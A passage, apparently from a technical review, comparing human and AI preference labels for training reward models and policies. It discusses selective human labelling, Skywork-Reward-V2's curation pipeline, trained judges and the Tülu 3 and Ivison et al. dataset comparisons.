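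Tuning is a smaller problem. The method finds the elbow and the knee from the reward model's scores, without human labels. The researchers set the two ratios by rules of thumb and limited experiments, and they appear to have chosen the subset size and the stopping point by accuracy on the test data. A developer could use a separate set of human-labelled pairs instead. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 90% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Those labels would add to the reported 6%, but only slightly for a dataset as large as hh-rlhf.

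### Beating the policy trained on all the human labels

The DPO policies in the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and human labels belong to a larger set of runs. Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader throughout:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate over SFT, hh-rlhf | Win rate over SFT, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
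| GPT-4o labels plus 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All edited human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Full method | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The 6.5-point advantage of human over GPT-4o labels in the earlier hh-rlhf comparison came from the edited labels. With people's original labels, the advantage is 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. AlpacaFarm is therefore the main remaining evidence for a human advantage in the direct swaps.

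A policy trained with 6% of the human labels beat one trained on all of them. The researchers attribute this to cleaner data, because each round leaves out the pairs whose labels look least reliable. The table supports this explanation. Reversing a quarter of the hh-rlhf labels to match a reward model raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%, with no AI judge involved. The targeted method goes further by having its final reward model label every pair, which smooths out inconsistent judgements.

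The linear classifier described earlier, whose labels gave better results than the original hh-rlhf labels under one training algorithm, also supports this. It learned from only 500 labelled pairs and matched the stored labels 57 to 62% of the time, according to *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*.

So the comparison tests the effect of processing the labels as much as the effect of using fewer human ones. A fairer baseline would filter and relabel the full set of human labels in the same way, and it might well do as well. The lead over the edited human labels is also small. It is 2.4 points on hh-rlhf and 2.1 on the summaries, which is close to the margin of error for a difference between two such win rates. Any bias in the AI grader towards AI labels probably doesn't explain the hh-rlhf result, because the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels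 alone did worst there.

### Hard pairs may be poor training data

A rule that finds the judge's mistakes may still pick pairs that improve the policy little in training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which two answers to label for each prompt. Thirty open models wrote the answers, and a set of small reward models predicted each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. An AI judge labeled the chosen pairs in place of people.

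One rule chose the two answers whose comparison was most uncertain. After DPO on these pairs, the policy improved on its starting model by an average of 1.6 points across four benchmarks, compared with 4.6 points for random pairs. Two other rules paired an answer likely to be strong with one likely to be weak, and the policies trained on those pairs gained 12.0 and 12.7 points. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones.

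Melikidze and colleagues explain that pairs with a large difference in quality give a clearer training signal. This is a problem for selective human labelling, because an AI judge needs the least help with those pairs. A person's verdict on two nearly equal answers may be right but of little use for DPO. It could be more useful for training a reward model, where uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones.

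The finding depends partly on the algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs also worked well when there were many of them. The experiment also differs from *RLTHF* in that Melikidze and colleagues could choose pairs from 30 answers per prompt. When the pairs are fixed, a developer can only decide who labels them.

### Dividing human labels among different people

So far, the aim has been to correct as many labels as possible, as if all people shared the same preferences, but an AI judge may predict some people's preferences much better than others'. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* reports that on PRISM, whose participants come from many countries, a pretrained model's internal activations separated chosen from rejected answers, but the separation shrank or disappeared after standard post-training. This suggests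 that preference training on mainstream data can make a model a worse judge for people outside the mainstream.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, split a fixed budget of human labels among people with this problem in mind. A small model, Qwen3 4B, reads each person's profile and predicts which of two answers that person would prefer. Three stronger models make the same prediction, and their average stands in for the unknown truth. If the small model gives the first answer a probability *p* and the stronger models' average is *μ*, the expected squared error of the small model's label is

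$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

If the small model gives the first answer a 90% chance and the stronger models give it 40%, the expected squared error is 0.49. If they all give it 50%, the error is 0.25, so a human label still has some value when no model favors either answer.

The method then asks whose labels to fix. Each person has a score *U*, equal to one minus the average squared error of the labels representing them. The value of asking person *i* about a pair is roughly proportional to

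$$s \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

where *w* is a priority that the developer assigns to that person and *ρ* controls how much extra weight goes to people with poor labels. At *ρ* = 1 there is no extra weight. At *ρ* = −5, the same expected error counts about twice as much for someone with a score of 0.75 as for someone with a score of 0.90.

With human labels for 20% of the pairs and equal priorities, this rule produced more accurate labels than any other practical rule with the same budget. On the Africa collection of the Roleplay dataset, for example, it raised the average score from 81.9 with AI labels only to 90.4, while random selection raised it to 85.5. Selecting pairs with knowledge of which labels were wrong would have raised it to 96.8, so the rule achieved a little over half of the possible gain.

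Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO and tested how well they predicted people's preferences on new pairs. With 20% of the labels, and when it prioritized a chosen group and people with poor labels, the method recovered 75 to 86% of the difference between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. An existing method that combines uncertainty with varied prompts recovered 50 to 59%. That lead was only 0.3 to 0.5 points, which suggests that the whole difference between the AI-label and true-label policies was just a few points.

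The priorities strongly affected the training labels but hardly affected the policy. When the researchers doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, with no extra weight for poor labels, more than a third of the human labels went to that group, and its label scores rose by 9 to 10 points. In two collections where they varied the priorities and then trained policies, no measure of the policy's accuracy for people in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points. Better selection improved the policies, but there is only weak evidence that a developer can use it to favour a particular group.

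The policy experiments also used synthetic preferences, since Roleplay consists of synthetic personas and a language model chose the answers each would prefer. The method did improve label accuracy on survey answers from 3,130 Americans, but the researchers trained no policies on those. Thirteen people also ranked answers from four policies for 96 combinations of persona and prompt, judging what would suit the persona rather than what they wanted themselves. On average, they ranked the selective policy about the same as the one trained on every true label (2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best), but they ranked the fully labelled policy first more often, 38% of the time against 27%.

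Ding and colleagues also describe hybrid preference routing (HyPER), a 2025 method that predicts how well reward models would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels. It uses these predictions to decide which pairs people should label. HyPER's tests covered reward models and best-of-N selection but not policy training.

### Counting labels and counting effort

All these results measure human effort by the number of labels. This assumes that every label takes the same effort and provides the same information, which isn't true for selected pairs. Close comparisons probably take longer than obvious ones. If the pairs a rule selects take three times as long as average, labelling 6% of the dataset takes 18% of the hours needed to label all of it. Simulations with stored labels can't measure this because nobody labels the pairs during the simulation.

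People can also give more than a single choice per comparison. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to compare two long answers about a document, highlight the passages they liked or disliked, and give reasons. This took 455 seconds per comparison, 9% longer than the 419 seconds needed just to choose between the answers.

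People marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then fixed these passages one at a time. Each revised version became the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it. One comparison gave about 10.4 training pairs instead of one, made up of the original choice and 4.7 revisions for each of the two answers. The human time per pair fell from 419 seconds to about 44.

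The researchers trained policies on several kinds of pairs, and four people compared the policies' answers on 40 new prompts. The results are Elo scores:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Simple choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first revision | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final revision | 277 | 1612 |
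| Each revision and the one before, reduced to 277 | 277 | 1620 |
| Each revision and the one before, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 |

The full set of revisions scored 169 points higher than simple choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. The 95% range for that win rate is wide, from about 51% to 81%, because all the scores are based on only 263 human comparisons. An AI grader that made many more comparisons found a larger lead of 253 points.

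Most of the improvement came from changing the kind of pair rather than adding more pairs. With 277 pairs each, training on revisions beat training on simple choices by 155 points. Using all 1,303 revisions added only 14 more, which could easily be chance. A person's complaint about a passage leads to a targeted improvement, while a simple choice between two answers may reward many differences at once. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against only counting pairs, and they left out the original choices when training on revisions.

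These revision pairs also don't fit the idea of a human share. Nobody compared the two versions in a pair, and training assumes the revised answer is better because it responds to a person's complaint, although the model could have introduced a new mistake while fixing the old one. If the human share counts only pairs in which a person chose the winner, it is zero here, even though every pair depends on a person reading an answer closely.

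Human labels can also go unused. In *VA-Judger*, people labelled 9,146 hard pairs and marked the qualities that supported each choice. Gemini then wrote a detailed assessment of each pair, which the researchers kept only if Gemini chose the same clip as the person and scored it higher on every quality the person had marked. 4,436 assessments passed, so more than half of the human-labelled pairs were not used in that stage of training.

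## Using human labels to instruct or train the AI judge

With selective labelling, each human label corrects one pair. A developer can also give the human labels to the AI judge, so that each one influences many later AI labels.

A comparison at matched cost suggests why this matters on a small budget. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on human preference pairs and, for the same money, on synthetic pairs that one language model wrote and another judged. They priced a human pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair at one or two cents. An AI judge then compared the models' answers with reference answers. For helpful dialogue, $1,000 bought 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The 769 pairs barely improved the models, while a few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the gain that synthetic data offered.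 At $13,000, human data did better than synthetic data for two of the three models on dialogue and for none on summaries. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources did no better than using the better source alone.

The prompts and answers differed along with the labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether people or AI are better labelers. It does suggest that a few hundred human pairs are too few to train a policy directly. They may still be enough to improve a judge if they are used as worked examples in its prompt, as training data or to filter its labels.

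### How Skywork-Reward-V2 spread its human labels

The largest open project of this kind is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which Skywork AI released in July 2025. Its researchers collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, with labels of very uneven quality, and tried to separate the good ones from the bad. They began with a seed set of 80,000 pairs, then ran eight rounds of the following steps:

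1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. People check some of the pairs under a strict protocol. Their labels form the "gold" set.
3. The researchers train a reward model on the "silver" set, which AI judges labelled, and test it on the gold set.
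4. For each gold pair, they search the unchecked pool for similar pairs. They fetch more of them when the reward model got the gold pair wrong or was unsure about it.
5. AI judges label the new pairs, which join the silver set. Each judge's prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. Several models vote, and each votes more than once.

In step 4, *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. The number of similar pairs to fetch is

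$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Each gold pair that the model ranks wrongly adds eight new pairs. A gold pair that it ranks correctly adds four new pairs if the model's confidence is 60%, and one if it is 90%. Human labels therefore determine which pairs the AI judges receive as well as how they judge them.

The eight rounds covered about a million pairs, and a second stage handled the rest without people. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair's original label only if this "gold" reward model agreed with it and either the best reward model from the eight rounds or the AI judges also agreed. About 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

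The researchers say that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, at most 2% of the final set. The true number may be much lower, because fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

The filter depended heavily on those labels. The researchers sampled pairs that the second stage had kept and pairs whose labels it would reverse, and asked people whether they agreed with the decision:

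| Reward models doing the filtering | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model, trained on human-checked pairs only | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The gold model was trained on far fewer pairs than the best model, yet it agreed with people more often. The comparison somewhat favours the gold model, because the people who checked the models probably applied standards similar to those used to label its training data.

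### Testing the Skywork ablations

The researchers measured progress by a reward model's average score on public benchmarks. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave a model no better than the seed model, so the volume of data could not explain the improvement. They then ran two sets of ablations on the first round only:

| Test | Setting | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| What filters the new pairs | AI judges alone | +0.1 |
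| | People | +2.3 over the seed model |
| | Adding similar human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts | +0.9 |
| How people label | Seeing only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| | Also seeing the AI-written descriptions and guidelines | +1.1 |
| | Full protocol, with search engines and language models | +3.2 |

The retrieved examples probably added their 0.9 points on top of human filtering. The paper calls the 0.9 a gain over raw AI annotation "in the human curation variant", and says that the chart's labels show changes between consecutive settings. This fits the second test, where the seed model scored 71.0 and the full method 74.2, which is exactly 71.0 + 2.3 + 0.9. If this reading is right, no ablation shows how much the examples help a developer who uses people only for them.

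Some of the smaller gains may be noise. In the second test, the same people labelled three different subsets of pairs, and reward models trained on these subsets before that labelling differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling is within that range, and the 0.7-point difference between unaided labelling and labelling with AI-written guidelines is barely outside it. The researchers accept that the 0.1-point gain from AI filtering is indistinguishable from zero. Only the gains of 2.3 and 3.2 points are clearly larger than the differences between subsets.

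In the second test, unaided people gained 0.4 points and people with the full protocol gained 3.2, so most of the benefit came from the assistance. Annotators could consult search engines and models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but were not allowed to rely on them completely. For objective questions, a language model had often checked the answers before the annotator saw them. Some of the paper's authors also worked as annotators. HelpSteer3's rules banned language model tools, so "human label" means something quite different in the two datasets.

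The project's agreement figures support the idea that people and AI judges make different mistakes. When AI judges relabelled the gold pairs on their own, they matched the existing labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. People without language models matched 81% and 76%, and AI judges with human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%. But the existing labels came from people who used AI tools, so the measure favours methods that combine people and AI. The retrieved examples also came from the same gold set as the pairs being relabelled, and near-duplicates could have made the task easier.

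In a comparison covering all eight rounds, the researchers took the same pairs the main pipeline gathered and filtered them with AI judges and each round's best reward model, without human-labelled examples.

| After | Human-guided filtering | AI-only filtering | Human-guided, wrong labels reversed | AI-only, wrong labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.0 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
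| Round 8 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |

After eight rounds, AI-only filtering scored about the same as human-guided filtering did after one. The researchers report a gap of 8 to 9 points between the versions that also train on reversed labels. Without reversed labels, the gap is 4.8 points. Reversing rejected labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, presumably because the AI-only filter was often wrong about which labels were mistakes. The comparison may understate the human contribution, since gold pairs had helped to choose the data that both versions filtered.

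This is the best evidence in the project that human guidance mattered, but it depends on the judges used at the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which labelled in the early rounds, averaged between 70 and 72 on these benchmarks. The seed reward model already scored 71.0, so it had little to learn from them. By the end of the project the researchers had added stronger judges, some with web search, and an ensemble of all their judges scored 86.0 without any reward-model training. They never reran the AI-only filter with this ensemble, so the 0.1-point result applies to mid-2025 judges at best. A 2026 judge might do much better without human examples.

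### What the finished reward model was good for

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger. The researchers also used it to train policies with reinforcement learning. The policy that started from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks, compared with 33.2 for the SFT model and 34.4 for a policy trained with an older, larger Skywork reward model. The researchers did not train a policy with a reward model from the AI-only pipeline, so the effect of the human labels on a policy is unknown.

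Melikidze and colleagues, who compared rules for choosing which answers to label, considered using the same reward model as their labeler. It scored higher on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, than the Qwen 3 235B judge they eventually chose. But in early experiments, its labels made the fine-tuned models significantly worse. This may differ from the Skywork results partly because Melikidze and colleagues used DPO and the Skywork researchers used reinforcement learning. As in the reversal that He and colleagues found, the labeler with the higher benchmark score was not the better one for training.

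### Human examples in the prompt

Two other studies put human-labelled examples or annotations in a judge's prompt and got opposite results. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) examines whether an AI agent's answer leaks private information or omits something it should have included. It showed AI judges what people had said about other answers to the same prompt. Agreement between every pair of judges rose, and the judges moved closer to the researchers' own careful labels on 60 answers.

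In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), putting examples in the prompt did poorly, and a simple correction fitted to a small number of human labels worked better. The judge gives a probability for each possible verdict, and a logistic regression learns to adjust these probabilities to match human verdicts. If the judge assigns 80% probability to a verdict whenever people split 60 to 40 in its favour, the regression can learn to lower that probability. This and related corrections consistently beat the raw judgements across the datasets.

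The difference may come from how closely the examples relate to the new case. *PrivacyAlign* gives the judge human annotations for the same prompt it has to judge, so people have already identified which information is sensitive. Skywork retrieves human labels for similar prompts, which is less direct but works for prompts that nobody has annotated. A handful of general examples gives the judge less information about the new case. Many labelling prompts contain no examples, including the one that Driss and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash.

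### Training the judge on a set of labels

A developer with several thousand labels can train the judge on them. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called GenRM. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each pair in a preference dataset several times, each time writing out its reasoning and giving a verdict. The researchers then use DPO to train the judge to favour reasoning that led to the labelled verdict over reasoning that did not.

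Mahan and colleagues present GenRM as a way to bring AI judgements closer to human ones, but they trained it mainly on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Their other training set, UltraInteract, covers mathematics, code and logic. Their results therefore show what a judge can learn from a fixed set of labels, but not that those labels need to come from humans.

They report that conventional reward models scored 9 to 36% higher, in relative terms, than untrained judges on prompts like those in the training data. On UltraFeedback the untrained judge matched 67.75% of labels and the reward models about 74%, a gap of 6 points. On UltraInteract the figures were 68.8% and about 94%, a gap of 25 points. Much of this advantage comes from learning the habits of one labeler, GPT-4, which an untrained judge has no reason to share in full.

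The trained judge generalized to new prompts better than the reward models did. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 81.9 on RewardBench, compared with 77.8 for the untrained judge. After training on UltraInteract, it scored 87.2 on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the untrained judge scored 76.6 and the conventional reward model scored below chance. Its score on the other questions fell from 78.0 to 75.0, so a developer who trains a judge on a small, narrow set of labels should check it on other kinds of prompts.

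Two months earlier, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, had trained a judge without any preference labels. For each of 20,582 reasoning questions from real users, a language model wrote a normal answer, then invented a similar but different question and answered that one well. The second answer does not answer the original question, so the researchers could mark it as worse without asking anyone.

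Llama 3 70B then judged each pair up to 15 times. The researchers kept one judgement that picked the right answer, fine-tuned the judge on these, and repeated the process with the improved judge. They put human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 through the same procedure. These are the scores on RewardBench, where the untrained judge scored 75.4:

| Round | Synthetic pairs | Human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
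| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 88.3 | not reported |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that synthetic training scored 88.3 against 85.6 for human labels, but this compares the fifth round of synthetic training with the first round of human training. Human labels did better in the first round, and synthetic pairs overtook them only in the third. The best scores from the two sources are 1.3 points apart, a small difference for this setup, where mixing the two kinds of pair in various proportions moved scores between 83.3 and 85.8 without any clear relation to the human share. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8, slightly above the best synthetic result without majority voting, so the training method may have lowered the scores from human labels.

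### Why synthetic pairs won there and AI labels failed at Skywork

The results of *Self-Taught Evaluators* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* are in tension. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, training a judge on pairs without human labels worked about as well as training it on human-labeled pairs, but in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI filtering alone achieved little. GenRM does not contradict *Self-Taught Evaluators*, because neither of GenRM's training sets isolates the effect of human labels.

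The most important difference is how each project got its labels. Skywork's judges chose between two existing answers, many of them close in quality, and their mistakes became training data. With the synthetic pairs, nobody had to choose, because the researchers had built one answer to be wrong. The way they built it also mattered. Simply asking a model to write a bad answer produced a judge that scored 80.7, about 3 points lower. This method only teaches a judge to spot the kinds of flaws that researchers can create on purpose. It can teach a judge to notice that an answer misses the question, but probably not which of two sound answers people would enjoy reading more.

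Results also depend on the benchmark, and RewardBench's overall score obscures large differences between categories. In the Chat-Hard category, the judge trained on synthetic pairs scored 84.2 in its fifth round, while the judge trained on human labels scored 77.2 in its last round. On reasoning questions, the human-label judge was ahead, by 85.1 to 81.0. Training improved agreement with human judgements only slightly on MT-Bench conversations, from 77.8% to 78.9%, but more on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, from 65.5% to 71.0%.

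The Skywork researchers' tests of public datasets show how much the ranking depends on the yardstick. They trained one reward model on each dataset with the same recipe:

| Training data | Who labelled it | RewardBench | Held-out Arena votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | 83.7 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 87.2 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| Arena, 100,000 votes | People | 74.5 | 69.4 | 61.7 |
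| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 85.0 | 64.4 | 68.8 |

Of all the datasets tested, Arena votes were the best training data for predicting other Arena votes, but they gave one of the weaker averages. UltraFeedback had the highest average of these four but predicted Arena votes 5 points less well. The datasets differ in size, prompts and answers as well as labels, so the table doesn't show which labeler is better in general. The results do suggest that human votes are most useful when the goal is to predict the votes of those same people. HelpSteer2 did much worse than HelpSteer3, so beating HelpSteer2 doesn't show that a dataset is better than the best human labels.

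Finally, the judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* started as Llama 3 70B Instruct, which had already been through post-training. Wang and colleagues state that their method needs a starting model already reasonably aligned with human preferences. The synthetic pairs improved judgement that the model already had and had partly learned from people.

### Judge-training comparisons from 2026

Several newer projects keep the human input but change its form. A plain label records which answer won but not why, which is a serious weakness when the judge learns from its own reasoning. If a judge guesses at random 15 times per pair, it will miss the right verdict every time on only about one pair in 33,000. Selecting judgements by whether their verdicts are right is therefore a weak test of their reasoning.

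*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used critiques written by people to train AI judges on their reasoning as well as their verdicts. The judges learned from 164,000 preference pairs by reinforcement learning, and they outperformed judges that started from the same base models but learned from verdicts alone. One of the six benchmarks, HelpSteer3, was also a source of the training pairs, so part of the lead may come from familiarity with that dataset's standards. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, conventional reward models did better than judges that write out their reasoning, but those judges improved much more as the models grew to 32 billion.

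*EnGRICH* (2026) uses a similar design with a smaller human part. Of its 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 (20%) have critiques derived from people's comments, and the other 48,000 have only a preference label. The 20% is the share of pairs with human reasons, not the share whose winner a person chose.

Human judgement can also come from ordinary users' reactions instead of from annotators paid to compare two answers. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on the feedback people give in real conversations with chatbots, and these models matched or beat conventional ones on several benchmarks.

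The nearest 2026 counterpart to *Self-Taught Evaluators* concerns video. For *IsoVRBench* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on pairs whose labels followed from how they had made the pair, then compared it with VideoReward, a model with the same design that had learned only from human preferences:

| Benchmark | Constructed labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 60.1 | 56.3 |
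| VideoGen-RewardBench | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| GenAI-Bench | 67.9 | 69.9 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 61.2 | 66.4 |

The human labels did better on three of the four benchmarks, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. The researchers argue that the exception, VBench-2.0, reveals a shortcut. It includes videos from two generators absent from VideoReward's training data. Compared with human ratings, VideoReward rated both of these too low and the two generators it had trained on too high. It had apparently learned which generators people tend to prefer and relied on that instead of looking closely at the video. A judge can score well on preference benchmarks this way, because knowing only which two generators made a pair is enough to predict 74 to 78% of the human labels. A judge trained on human labels can therefore score well on familiar generators and still be a poor guide to new ones, which are what a developer needs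 it to judge.

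## Comparisons made while building Tülu, Olmo and Nemotron

Developers of open models try several preference datasets, keep the mix that scores best on their benchmarks, and publish the recipe. These comparisons use more data than most of the controlled swaps, but they usually change the prompts, answers, labels and dataset size at the same time.

Two organisations have published enough detail for readers to follow their choices over several years. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that makes the Tülu and Olmo models, has relied on AI labels and, more recently, on preference pairs that nobody labels. NVIDIA, which makes the Nemotron models, has kept paying for human labels.

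### Fourteen datasets on one model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran DPO on 14 public preference datasets, starting each run from the same SFT model, Tülu 2 13B. They scored each trained model on 11 benchmarks and averaged the results over six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. People labelled six of the datasets, and two use votes from websites. The other six are synthetic, with preferences based on answers that language models wrote or judged.

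| Dataset | Source of preferences | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| hh-rlhf | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| PRM800K | People | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
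| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback, average of separate scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
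| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| Orca pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |

Policies trained on the synthetic datasets average 58.6 and those trained on the human datasets 55.9, and the best three policies all learned from synthetic data. Much of the gap comes from the two sets of Arena votes, without which the human average is 57.3. Policies trained on these votes followed instructions well but lost about 25 to 34 points on safety. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

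Only the two AlpacaFarm rows come close to isolating the effect of the labeler. The policy trained on GPT-4 labels scored 0.7 points higher here than the one trained on human labels, whereas Dubois and colleagues had found the human-label policy five points ahead when people judged the outputs. The GPT-4 set has twice as many pairs, and neither policy differs from the SFT model by more than 0.6 points, so this result is weak evidence about which labels are better.

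Size also explains part of UltraFeedback's lead. Ivison and colleagues trained on subsets of it. Three subsets of 10,000 pairs, grouped by the strength of the models that wrote the answers, scored between 57.3 and 58.1. Two subsets of about the same size, each with prompts from a single source, scored 58.1 and 58.6. HelpSteer's 9,270 human-labelled samples scored 58.0, so human and AI labels performed about equally at around 10,000 pairs. A random 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback might have scored higher than these narrower subsets, since variety probably helps.

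For hh-rlhf, size is not the explanation. Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets down to 60,908 pairs and trained on them with both DPO and PPO (Arena 2023 kept its 20,465 pairs). These are the average scores:

| Dataset | Source of preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| hh-rlhf | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
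| StackExchange | Web votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the datasets ranked in the same order under both methods. With equal numbers of pairs, UltraFeedback beat hh-rlhf by 3.2 points under DPO and 4.3 under PPO. GPT-4 grades some of the benchmarks, which could favour a policy trained on UltraFeedback, since GPT-4 also labelled that dataset. But UltraFeedback also led by more than three points on reasoning problems, where a program checks the final answer.

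HelpSteer matched hh-rlhf with about one-seventeenth as many pairs. Its labelers scored several qualities of each answer separately instead of giving one overall judgment, and Ivison and colleagues found that datasets built this way tended to do better. With GPT-4 as the only labeler, averaging its separate scores for UltraFeedback also gave a slightly better policy than using its overall score (61.0 against 60.3).

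The researchers also trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pooled with five other datasets, a total of 260,000 pairs, about 30% of them human-labelled. The 13-billion-parameter reward model improved from 61.0 to 79.8 on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it scored 61.6, compared with 62.2 for UltraFeedback alone. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's score also fell slightly, from 62.8 to 61.8. The pool also contained web votes and more synthetic pairs, and the PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback, so the human labels may not have caused the drop. Still, this is another case where a reward model with better accuracy on a public test did not produce a better policy.

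### How Tülu 3 tested its AI labels

For their next model, Ai2's researchers built new preference data with an updated version of the UltraFeedback method. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe it in three steps:

1. For each prompt, four models picked at random from a pool write an answer. For some prompts, one answer comes from the SFT model that the developers are about to tune.
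2. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
3. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the chosen one. The rejected one comes at random from the answers with lower averages.

No person compared any answers in this process. About 7% of the pairs in the mix for the 8-billion-parameter model had no ratings at all. For these, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and an answer to the easier prompt became the rejected answer to the original. Tülu 3 is therefore evidence about which AI labels work well, but only indirect evidence about whether people would have labelled better.

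Lambert and colleagues did run one clean test, in which they changed only the AI judge. Five judges rated the same answers to 10,000 randomly chosen UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers trained a policy with DPO on each judge's labels:

| Judge | Average benchmark score of the policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

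The whole range is 0.7 points. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT model five times with different random seeds, the average varied by 0.3 points, so most of the gaps between neighbouring judges could be due to chance. They chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and convenient.

Replacing GPT-4o with a much smaller open model lowered the score by 0.7 points, which is reassuring for anyone picking an AI judge. But a moderately better human labeler might raise the score by no more than that, which limits what such benchmarks can show about human labelers. The win rates over the SFT model in Google's experiment had the same problem.

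#### The win over HelpSteer2

The final Tülu 3 mix produced a better 8-billion-parameter policy than HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's human-labelled dataset. The two datasets differ in at least three ways besides the source of their labels, so the AI labels may not explain the improvement.

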